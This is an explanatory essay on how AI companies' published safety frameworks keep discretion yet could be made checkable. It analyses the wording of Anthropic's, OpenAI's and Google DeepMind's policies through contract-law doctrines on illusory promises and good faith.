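# How AI companies' safety commitments can keep discretion and still be checked

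## What AI safety commitments promise and why they leave room for judgement

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding it. Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the company will put certain protections in place before releasing the model, and in some cases before training it further.

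Almost every such promise leaves something for the company to decide. Somebody has to judge whether the model really has the dangerous ability, whether the protections are good enough, and whether the policy itself still makes sense. Lawyers call this discretion, which means a power that the text gives one party to decide something that affects what that party owes. A company needs some discretion, but it can also use it to stop a commitment from constraining what it does, either leaving the words in place or changing them with little notice. The difficulty is to word a commitment so that it preserves the useful discretion and stays checkable, meaning that someone outside the company could find out whether the company kept it from evidence they can get.

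### The frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The practice spread later that May, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. From the start, the companies have had the discretion to set the thresholds and judge what mitigation is adequate.

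Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to less than earlier versions did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Under the current text, Anthropic makes fewer promises of its own and offers the rest as recommendations to the whole industry.

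The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous ability. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company announced in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it was rewriting the rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the framework when it announced, in *Path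 to Astra*, the first model it had ever placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no successor to the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025, ties protections to "critical capability levels", which serve the same purpose as OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds.

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish some form of safety framework. Anthropic addresses these requirements in separate documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

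### The parts of a commitment

Here is an invented commitment, shorter than any real one:

> If our Safety Officer reasonably concludes that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, we will use our best efforts to install strong safeguards before release, unless a competitor has released a similar model without them. We will publish the conclusion within 30 days, and our board will review any breach.

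It has eight working parts. The right-hand column of the table gives real wording for each, taken from various clauses of Anthropic's current policy.

| Part | In the invented sentence | In Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the event or finding that makes the duty apply | a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon | "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI |
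| Decider: who makes the finding | our Safety Officer | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" |
| Standard: the test the decider applies | reasonably concludes | "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" |
| Duty: what the company must then do | install strong safeguards before release | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
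| Effort: how hard it must try | use our best efforts | "make a significant effort to meet or exceed" a rival's measure |
| Exit: what releases it | unless a competitor has released a similar model | "no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Reporting: what outsiders learn | publish the conclusion within 30 days | a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" |
| Consequence: what follows a breach | our board will review any breach | "appropriate and proportional corrective action" |

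A commitment binds a company only about as tightly as its loosest part. In the invented sentence, the company owes nothing until the Safety Officer reaches a conclusion, and the officer has no deadline for reaching one. The reporting clause has the same gap, because until then there is no conclusion to publish. Single words matter too. Without the word "reasonably", an honest but foolish belief that the model is harmless would be enough to keep the safeguards off.

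A single commitment can combine a firm duty with conditions that the company judges for itself. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to complete an outside review whenever a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions, which are passages that the company removes before publication. The duty is not limited to "best efforts". But a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is, and redactions are significant only if one of four people or bodies inside Anthropic's governance structure judges them so. One of the four is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its mission. The trust can also demand a review on its own initiative, which is useful because it has no stake in the release date.

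### Why companies do not simply write fixed rules

The simplest reason to leave room for judgement is that tests go out of date. Anthropic's first policy specified a full round of testing every three months, 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and a safety margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. After a year, Anthropic checked its record against the policy and listed where it had fallen short. One round of tests had finished three days late. Staff had replaced the specified autonomy tasks with ones they thought better. Some tests lacked basic prompting techniques, and in one domain the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, which no one could confidently predict with the methods available at the time. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It lengthened the testing interval to six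 months and replaced the prescribed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

Moving from fixed testing deadlines to judgements about safety arguments was reasonable, but it made compliance harder to check. A test that finishes three days late makes little difference to safety, but nobody can dispute that it was late, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a safety argument is good enough.

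Ideas about the threats change as well. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive online, at the level described in the company's first policy, did not warrant stricter safeguards, and made that threshold a checkpoint for further testing. It revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. It has also reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice this year, in April and July. The July change came because people involved in the discussion could not tell whether steady progress would count if AI tools were masking an underlying slowdown. Anthropic decided that it would not. Nobody writing a policy in 2023 would have included a clause to settle that question.

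Even when a threshold stays the same, it may be unclear whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. It said that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing does not show the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human participants might settle the question, but they take so long that a stronger model is released before the results are ready.

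Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not provide for every situation that may arise, and in practice nearly all contracts are incomplete. Suppose a caterer promises salmon for a hundred wedding guests, and a week before the wedding the fishery closes. The couple could have negotiated a substitute for each dish in each kind of shortage, but nobody would pay for the hours that would take. So the contract either has a phrase such as "or a comparable dish", which gives the caterer some discretion, or has nothing, and the parties have to sort it out. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract does not cover a situation, the owner of the asset decides. An AI company owns its model, so a gap in its safety framework leaves the company with discretion and no standard for using it, which is why a vague clause can be better than none.

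Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules, such as "do not exceed 30 miles an hour", and standards, such as "drive at a safe speed". Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone drives, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards, considering conditions such as fog or a wet road. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that recur thousands of times. Frontier models appear a few times a year and each is new in some respect, which favours standards. The phrases "sufficiently minimized" and "a strong argument" are both standards.

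In Kaplow's account, a driver who thinks 60 was safe has to persuade a magistrate, but a company usually judges for itself whether it has complied with its safety framework. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes roughly this complaint about the 2025 text: its sections on safeguards generally contain nothing about the level of assurance OpenAI must reach, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

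### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

The best argument for more discretion comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with the testing organisation METR on the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. He argues that hard thresholds make the people who have to apply them less honest.

Under the old policy, crossing the next thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without halting development, or nearly halting it, possibly for years. He also thought that a halt by one company would do little good, because rivals would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too unclear to persuade governments to stop them. On this view, anyone at Anthropic who declared a threshold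 crossed would have done the company enormous harm for no clear public benefit. Karnofsky reports feeling heavy pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls. He argues that without the automatic penalty, staff can record the level of risk as they see it.

One decision by Anthropic gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 replaced the old thresholds, the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model despite this finding. It also said that ruling the threshold out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company was therefore making a consequential yes-or-no decision on evidence subjective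 enough for pressure to influence the result, though this does not show that it did.

Critics answer that discretion leaves the commercial pressure in place and makes it harder to see when a company gives in. A finding of danger delays the product, and a company that takes danger seriously will face that delay however its policy is worded. A company that gives in under a fixed threshold has to miss that published threshold or visibly move it, whereas under a flexible standard it can give in when making a judgement that would read much the same either way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identified flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if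 it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Events in November 2026 supported both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. So Anthropic did make the declaration when it no longer faced the old penalty, but METR thought it might have been due months earlier.

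Karnofsky and the critics are partly talking about different parts of the commitment. Karnofsky objects that the duty was so heavy that it distorted the finding, while the critics object mostly to who decides and by what standard. A company could lighten the duty while tightening the rules on who makes the finding and what reasons they must publish, and Karnofsky's argument gives no reason not to. He concedes that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing. He expects outsiders to compare companies' published risk reports and embarrass the weak ones, which only works if the reports contain enough information to compare.

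### How a company can hollow out a commitment

Each part of the sentence gives a company a way to avoid the commitment. A company that is busy and reads the evidence optimistically could do so in several of these ways without acting in bad faith.

- The company never makes the finding that would start the duty.
- It redefines the threshold as its models come close.
- It gives the decision to someone whose job depends on the release.
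- It calls whatever safeguards it already has "adequate".
- It counts a token attempt as an effort.
- It points to a reckless competitor and takes the exit.
- It publishes the conclusion and redacts the reasons.
- It rewrites the policy shortly before the policy would bite.
- It breaks the promise, and nothing happens.

### Why contract law is useful here

A framework is usually not a contract with the public. A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something, and members of the public have given Anthropic or OpenAI nothing in return for these policies. Most people who catch a company breaking its framework therefore cannot sue for breach of contract, though other legal routes may exist.

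Contracts nonetheless often leave the same kind of discretion. An employer promises a bonus "at its discretion", a buyer has to pay only if "satisfied" with the goods, or a distributor promises "best efforts" to sell a product. People have disputed such phrases for well over a century, and judges have had to decide whether the promise still binds the party with the discretion and whether that party used it honestly. As a result, much contract wording has known effects, unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimized" in AI safety commitments.

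A phrase that works well in a contract may be of little use in a safety framework unless the company also has to write down its reasons when it makes a decision and show them to someone. A court can order a company to hand over its emails and make the person who decided testify, but a member of the public reading a framework can do neither.

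## When a promise leaves so much choice that it promises nothing

American lawyers call words an "illusory promise" when they sound like a promise but leave performance entirely to the speaker's choice. The usual authority is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, though it is not legislation. Section 2, reprinted in *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), defines a promise as an intention expressed in a way that justifies the listener "in understanding that a commitment has been made". According to a comment on section 77, words that make performance "entirely optional" are not a promise.

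In Open Casebook's *Illusory Promises*, a seller who offers a car for $500 "if I feel like it" has offered nothing, but an offer to sell it if it rains tomorrow is real because the seller does not control the weather. An offer to sell "if I mow the lawn tomorrow" is probably illusory, since the seller decides whether to mow. The invented commitment in the previous section has the same flaw, since it depends on the company's own Safety Officer.

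The rule matters in court because a contract is an exchange. If one side's promise is illusory, the other side has received nothing for its own promise and doesn't have to keep it. So the person who calls a promise illusory is often trying to get out of a contract.

### Strong v. Sheffield

A man owed an overdue debt to a creditor named Strong. Strong took a note from him, payable on demand, and the man's wife signed it as security. In return, Strong said he would hold the note "until such time as I want my money". He waited about two years and then sued the wife.

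In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), Chief Judge Andrews held for New York's highest court that Mrs. Sheffield owed nothing. Strong had promised to wait only until he wanted his money, so he could have sued on the day he received the note without breaking his word. A promise to wait for a fixed period or a reasonable time would have been enough to bind her. Andrews accepted that when a creditor agrees to wait and nobody mentions a period, courts assume a reasonable one. But the court could not do so here, because Strong had expressly kept the right to decide when to demand payment.

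Strong's two years of waiting did not help him, because the court tested the exchange "by the agreement, and not by what was done under it". Similarly, if an AI company has behaved well for years under a loose policy, its record is good evidence about the company, but it does not show that the policy required that behavior.

### How courts rescue a discretionary promise

Strong's words gave the court little basis for limiting the discretion. Where the words allow it, judges often read in a limit so that the deal remains binding.

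In *Mattei v. Hopper*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1958, Mattei, a developer planning a shopping centre, agreed to buy the neighbouring land. He had 120 days to complete the purchase, which depended on his broker obtaining leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The owner backed out before the 120 days were up. She argued that Mattei could have called any lease unsatisfactory, so he had promised nothing and she was free to withdraw. The trial judge agreed, but the Supreme Court held that Mattei had to judge the leases in good faith and could refuse to buy only if they honestly dissatisfied him. If land prices had collapsed but the leases satisfied him, he would still have had to buy, and that obligation was enough to make his promise binding. The court did not ask whether a reasonable buyer would have been satisfied, because a lease has too many features for that test to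 be practical.

In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), the court enforced a promise that the contract did not state. Lady Duff-Gordon was a fashion designer whose name helped sell clothes. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right, for at least a year, to place her endorsements and license her designs, and they agreed to split the profits. She then endorsed other companies' goods without telling him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that the contract didn't require him to do any work. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a bare majority of New York's highest court, found an implied promise to make reasonable efforts. Her only pay was half of what Wood's work brought in, and no one else could do that work while his exclusive right lasted. If Wood was free to do nothing, she had signed away her business without being promised anything in return, and Cardozo did not believe that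 either of them had meant that. Wood had also promised her monthly accounts, which would be odd if he might never have any sales.

In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), both sides accepted that there was a contract but disagreed about how much freedom it gave. Morin put up aluminium walls for an extension to a General Motors factory in Indiana. The contract made all work subject to final approval by General Motors' agent and left disputes about quality "strictly with the Owner". The agent looked at the walls in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, decided that their finish was not uniform, and rejected them. Baystone, the main contractor, had another firm replace the walls and refused to pay Morin the balance of about $23,000.

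The jury found for Morin after the judge told them to ask whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict. Judge Richard Posner explained that courts use the reasonable-owner test for commercial quality and mechanical fitness, which other people can assess, and the honesty test for matters of personal taste, such as a commissioned portrait. He admitted that the contract's wording favoured General Motors. But the wording was standard-form, the building was a factory, and he doubted that Morin had meant to let its payment depend on someone's personal judgement of how the aluminium looked.

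Whether a model's safeguards are adequate is partly like the question in Morin, since outside specialists can test whether they stop an attack. It is also partly like the question in Mattei, because the overall judgement combines many uncertain factors and specialists disagree about how to weigh them. The Restatement prefers the reasonable-person test wherever it is practicable, but a company can settle which test applies by writing "reasonably" into its commitment.

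In each of these cases, the judge rescued a bargain by asking what two sides who both expected to gain from it must have meant. Nobody paid for a safety framework, so courts lack that reason to read one generously, and a reader should not assume that a court would supply the missing word.

### A test for the words in a framework

The cases suggest testing any commitment by asking whether it could ever require the speaker to do something it would prefer not to do. Strong's promise could not, but Mattei would have had to buy in a falling market if the leases were good, Wood had to work even in a month when he would rather not, and Baystone had to pay for an ordinary wall even though General Motors disliked it.

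Phrases that plainly pass the test are binding in this sense, whether or not anyone can sue over them. Those that pass only if the reader adds a duty of honesty or effort, as Cardozo did, are rescuable, and the rest are empty. The table applies the test to phrases from version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Phrase | What it is attached to | When must the company act against its preference? | Result |
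|---|---|---|---|
| "we will" | publish a Risk Report every three to six months | when the six months are up and the findings are embarrassing | binding |
| "we also aim to" | have credible, independent outsiders review those reports | when a review is feasible but unwelcome, if "aim" implies a real attempt | rescuable |
| "would strongly consider" | pausing in cases that the policy does not list | it must think about a pause, but never has to pause | empty as a promise to pause |
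| "we may" | tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | never | empty |
| "we cannot commit" | following the industry-wide recommendations alone | never | empty, and openly so |

Whether a clause says "will" or "should" is a poor guide to its strength. Under its policy, Anthropic "will" delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model, but only until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. At most, this obliges the company to hold that belief honestly. Anthropic also "will" either keep its practice in line with the protections described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy departures from them. This choice does not make the promise illusory, because only an unlimited option does that, according to *Sec 43 Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a passage from Samuel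 Williston's contracts treatise reproduced by Chest of Books. But if such a promise is broken, the damages reflect the least valuable alternative, which here is a report of the change. The company also "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from raising the risk much, which can be read as a real obligation.

In April 2026, Anthropic added the "strongly consider" clause to make clear that it might pause even in situations outside its listed commitments. The clause is useful because nobody inside the company can then argue that the list rules out any other pause. But it only gives permission, and an outsider could hardly catch the company breaking it.

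"We cannot commit" offers the least assurance of any phrase in the table, but it is also the least misleading. Under section 2 of the Restatement, no listener could be justified in taking it as a commitment. Less blunt wording is more likely to deceive, because readers may rely on a promise that the company does not think it has made.

The test sets a low bar. A promise made in the Sahara to sell a car if it rains is still a promise, though it has little value because rain is so rare there. Section 33 of the Restatement separately requires that a contract's terms "provide a basis for determining the existence of a breach". A promise to make "a significant effort" may oblige a company to do something it dislikes and still leave room for dispute about whether it did enough.

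### Two studies of what the frameworks require

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of close reading to a whole framework, using a method borrowed from the study of physical objects. An affordance is what an object makes possible for a particular user. A football, for example, affords a game to someone who finds it and knows how to play. The paper's version of the method uses six verbs to describe how an object can affect an action: allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand and refuse. Only "demand" and "refuse" leave no choice. The paper assigns one of these verbs to each relevant clause of OpenAI's April 2025 text for each of three decision-makers: the chief executive or a delegate, the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee.

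They found no demands in the framework. They also compared it with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The board's committee may reverse the chief executive's decision but does not have to. The only provision they classed as a "refuse" stops the advisory group from blocking the chief executive's decision by declining to take part.

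That is good evidence about who holds the power, but the main finding is harsher than contract law would be. Coggins and colleagues deny that the framework demands anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of every published policy, however strict, and a signed contract is also only a document. A judge would ask what the words require. If OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" is read as the court read "satisfactory" in Mattei, the chief executive can overrule the advisers but can't release a High model while believing that the risks are still too high. That promise is weak, and OpenAI weakens it further by letting its leadership accept residual risks, but I would not call it empty.

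Two of Coggins and colleagues' supporting points are weaker. The framework's first version had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped in 2025, saying they had played no part in running the process. In their view, this encourages the release of medium-risk models, though "allows" seems more accurate. They also doubt the board committee's independence because the chief executive, Sam Altman, helps lead it. But they rely on an announcement from May 2024, and Altman left the committee that September.

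*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four subject areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

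Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational, so these scores are less bad than they look. A more useful comparison is 51%, which an imaginary company would score by copying, for each criterion, the best wording that any company had already been willing to publish.

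In the detailed scores, nine of the twelve companies got 50% or more for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. All twelve scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. So the typical framework, like Mattei's contract with its word "satisfactory", is fairly clear about who decides but vague about the test that person must apply.

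While the study was under way, two companies loosened their wording in ways that, under the test above, turned duties into permissions. Between February and August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places, and a commitment to immediately notify law enforcement became "we may notify". Google DeepMind had written that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In the third version of its framework, this became "may be updated if deemed necessary".

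Anthropic's 34% is the score for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the company has since rewritten the whole document. The current text has no unconditional promise to pause, but it requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report and to get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers. The old score doesn't show whether the new text would do better or worse. OpenAI's rewrite is under way, so the analysis by Coggins and colleagues may soon be out of date too.

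Small differences between the scores mean little. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 35% for governance in their results and 39% in their discussion, a bigger gap than the one between OpenAI's and Anthropic's overall scores. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. An average can also hide the most important clause, because a company could earn marks for dozens of sound procedures while keeping an unlimited right to release the model anyway.

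A score for wording also can't measure conduct or the quality of a threshold. A company that sets its danger threshold far too high still gets credit for having one. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% because Meta's text was more explicit, but the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Conduct can be better or worse than a promise requires. Strong waited two years although he had promised nothing. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them.

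## How courts judge whether discretion was used honestly

A company can make a binding promise and still keep wide discretion over how to carry it out. If the other side claims the company abused that discretion, a court must decide what counts as abuse. Lawyers call the company's duty here good faith, and courts in Canada, England and the United States disagree about what it requires. Under the narrowest test, a court asks only whether the company misled anyone. English judges may also ask whether the company considered the right things and reached a result that a rational person could reach. Canadian judges ask whether the company used its discretion for the purpose for which it was granted. Several American courts first ask whether the contract's wording leaves room for any of these questions.

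The tests require different evidence. An outsider can easily read a company's safety framework and public statements, but can rarely find out what its officers knew or why they acted.

### Honesty

Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans in Alberta for Can-Am. His three-year contract renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. Larry Hrynew, who also sold for Can-Am, wanted Bhasin's market and repeatedly proposed a merger, which Bhasin refused each time. When the provincial regulator told Can-Am to appoint someone to audit its dealers, Can-Am chose Hrynew. Bhasin objected to a competitor reading his records, and Can-Am falsely told him that Hrynew had to keep them confidential. Meanwhile, Can-Am had sent the regulator a plan that put Bhasin's agency under Hrynew's. When Bhasin asked whether the merger was a "done deal", a Can-Am official avoided the question. In May 2001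 Can-Am gave notice that it would not renew his contract, and Hrynew's agency then took most of Bhasin's sales staff.

In *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that Can-Am had broken its contract with Bhasin by using the notice clause dishonestly, even though it had followed the clause exactly. Justice Cromwell recognised a duty in every contract not to "lie or otherwise knowingly mislead each other" about performance. The duty does not require either side to put the other's interests first or to volunteer information. For example, a tenant who decides in January to leave in September can wait until notice is due to tell the landlord. Because Can-Am was free not to renew, Bhasin received nothing for the lost renewal, but he received $87,000 for the value of the business that he could have saved if Can-Am had been honest with him.

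Can-Am told outright lies, but six years later the court dealt with a more ordinary kind of deception. Mr. Callow's company cleared snow for a group of condominium corporations, which could end the contract for any reason on ten days' notice. In 2013 they decided to end it before the next winter but did not tell him, and they let him think they were happy with his work and would probably renew. He did extra jobs for free that summer to encourage them to renew. In September they gave him ten days' notice, which was too late for him to find other winter work.

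In *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the corporations had breached the contract. They had no duty to reveal their decision, but they could not encourage a belief they knew was false. According to Bennett Jones' *Silence Can Breach the Contractual Duty of Good Faith Honesty*, the majority said that misleading conduct can include "half-truths, omissions, and even silence, depending on the circumstances". Callow recovered his lost profit because the court reasoned that he would have earned at least as much elsewhere if the corporations had not misled him (Leitch, 2025, *The obligation of good faith in the performance of Canadian contracts*).

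Justice Côté dissented because, in her view, the corporations had neither lied nor knowingly misled him. She also saw a practical problem, which is that a business now has to guess how the other side will interpret its silence (Lenczner Slaght, 2020). Her worry is fair, because the law allows a party to keep a decision to itself but forbids it to create a false impression, and a party that chats in a friendly way about next winter without mentioning its decision may be doing both.

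Dishonesty is hard to prove because somebody has to show what the decider knew and compare it with what the decider said. *Icetrading Inc v Trayanov, 2025 ONCA 793* (Jordaan, 2025) describes one such case, in which a seller needed municipal approval to turn a property into condominium units. The municipality recommended a different route, but the seller persisted and kept suggesting that the plan could succeed while the buyer spent money on improvements. The Ontario Court of Appeal found no dishonesty, because nothing showed that the seller knew the application would fail. The proposal's "amateurish" quality helped the seller's defence because it suggested that the seller did not know.

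Under a safety framework, a company would fail the honesty test if it announced "our tests found no dangerous ability" after its staff had convinced it that the tests did not work. It would pass if it sincerely trusted bad tests or if it announced nothing.

### Rationality and process

Renford Braganza, the chief engineer on an oil tanker managed by BP, disappeared one night in May 2009 in the middle of the North Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", he had died through his own wilful act, default or misconduct. BP set up an inquiry to see whether it could improve its systems. The inquiry found six factors pointing towards suicide and concluded that suicide was the most likely explanation. A BP manager, Mr Sullivan, relied on the inquiry's report, made no inquiries of his own and concluded that Braganza's widow was owed nothing.

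In *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited* (2015), the UK Supreme Court faulted how Sullivan had formed his opinion but did not find that he had been dishonest. Lady Hale, who gave the lead judgment, borrowed the test English judges use to review public officials' decisions. Under that test, a court considers whether the decider took the relevant matters into account (the process limb) and whether a rational decider could have reached the result (the outcome limb). The court checks for abuse, particularly where the decider has a conflict of interest, rather than making the decision afresh. BP had such a conflict because its own opinion determined whether it had to pay.

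Sullivan's fault lay in how he reached his decision. Because suicide is inherently improbable, he should have had in mind that only cogent evidence could establish it. The six factors were "straws in the wind", and he should have weighed them against Braganza's normal behaviour shortly before he vanished, his worry about the weather and his Catholic faith. The inquiry had also been looking into a different question. BP could have said that it was unable to form an opinion instead of choosing between suicide and accident. Mrs Braganza won by three votes to two and recovered US$230,265 plus interest, according to Clarkslegal's *Discretionary right in contract*.

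The judges agreed on the test but disagreed about the result. Lord Neuberger, dissenting with Lord Wilson, accepted that courts should review decisions like BP's much as they review official ones. But he thought that a judge should treat the company's finding roughly as an appeal court treats a trial judge's, and that BP's reasons, taken together, were cogent enough. The Court of Appeal had also found BP's conclusion reasonable.

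An AI company could easily repeat two of Sullivan's mistakes. A safety officer might take results from a test of how useful a model is to working biologists and use them to show that the model cannot help a beginner. Or the officer might treat weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety, when the honest finding is that nobody can tell. Lady Hale's point about improbability applies too. If the last model came close to a danger threshold, a finding that its stronger successor is far below it needs unusually good evidence.

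The process limb needs a record of what the decider read and considered. It is the most promising of the tests for a safety framework because it doesn't require proof of a bad motive. However, it has had only modest success in English courts. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* describes a "lukewarm reception" in commercial cases. BP, the defendant in *Braganza*, was an employer with a special duty of trust towards its staff, and judges are slower to protect one business from another. The headlines in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Banking Litigation Notes* show the pattern. In June 2024 the High Court applied a duty of rationality to a discretion to make a margin call, which is a demand for more security. In March 2025 it held that a lender pursuing its own commercial interests was not irrational.

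Courts could still extend the duty. Linklaters' *A Decade of Braganza* reports that Lord Leggatt, in a 2024 case about the supermarket Tesco, suggested that it may apply more broadly than judges had so far considered. His remarks were not binding, and *A Constraint on or Protection from the Exercise of Contractual Discretions* (Wilken, 2026) describes a continuing debate between him and Lord Sales.

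### Purpose

The English judge Lord Northington wrote in 1758 that anyone with a power "must execute it bona fide for the end designed". The modern Canadian version comes from a dispute between Metro, the body responsible for waste disposal around Vancouver, and Wastech, which carried its waste under a twenty-year contract signed in 1996. Wastech took the waste to three disposal sites and earned more when Metro chose a distant one. The contract aimed for Wastech's costs to be 89% of its revenue, but did not guarantee this in any particular year. It also gave Metro "absolute discretion" over how much waste went to the farthest site. In 2011 Metro sent more waste to a nearer site, and Wastech missed the target.

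An arbitrator decided for Wastech because Metro had left it no chance of reaching the target. Two lower courts disagreed, as did the Supreme Court of Canada in *Wastech v. Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District* (2021). The Supreme Court held that a party breaches the duty of good faith when it uses a discretion in a way unconnected to the purposes for which the contract gave it. The contract gave Metro this discretion so that it could run an efficient service and keep costs down, and Metro had used it for that. The harm to Wastech did not prove a breach, because even wiping out the other side's benefit is only a possible sign that the decider had some other purpose.

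Courts look for the purpose of a discretion mainly in the contract. Here they found it partly in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs to which lawyers often give little weight. *Supreme Court of Canada Imposes Good Faith Limits* (Bower, Theroux and colleagues, 2021) quotes another part of the judgment, which says that the range of reasonable outcomes is smaller where a discretion concerns something "readily susceptible" to objective measurement. A company would therefore have less latitude in deciding whether a model passed a defined test than in deciding whether society is ready for the model.

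To apply the purpose test, a court needs the text, which establishes what the power is for, and evidence of what the decision-maker was trying to do. Anyone can get the text of a published framework. Evidence of the decision-maker's purpose will usually be in emails and minutes, unless the decision itself is so arbitrary that no proper purpose could explain it.

Law professors have argued over whether good faith has a single core of this kind. Steven Burton proposed one in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1981. In his theory, each side gives up certain opportunities when it signs a contract, and a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion to take one of them back. Mattei, the developer in the previous section who could reject leases that did not satisfy him, gave up the chance to spend his money elsewhere if land prices fell. If he had rejected good leases because prices had fallen,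 he would have been taking back that chance. If he had rejected leases because the tenants looked unreliable, he would only have been leaving the seller with a risk that the contract had already placed there.

Robert Summers had argued in 1968 that good faith has no such core. He called it an "excluder", a phrase with no positive content that rules out various kinds of bad conduct, such as evading the spirit of the deal, slacking off, and abusing a power to decide whether the other side has complied. The Restatement largely followed him.

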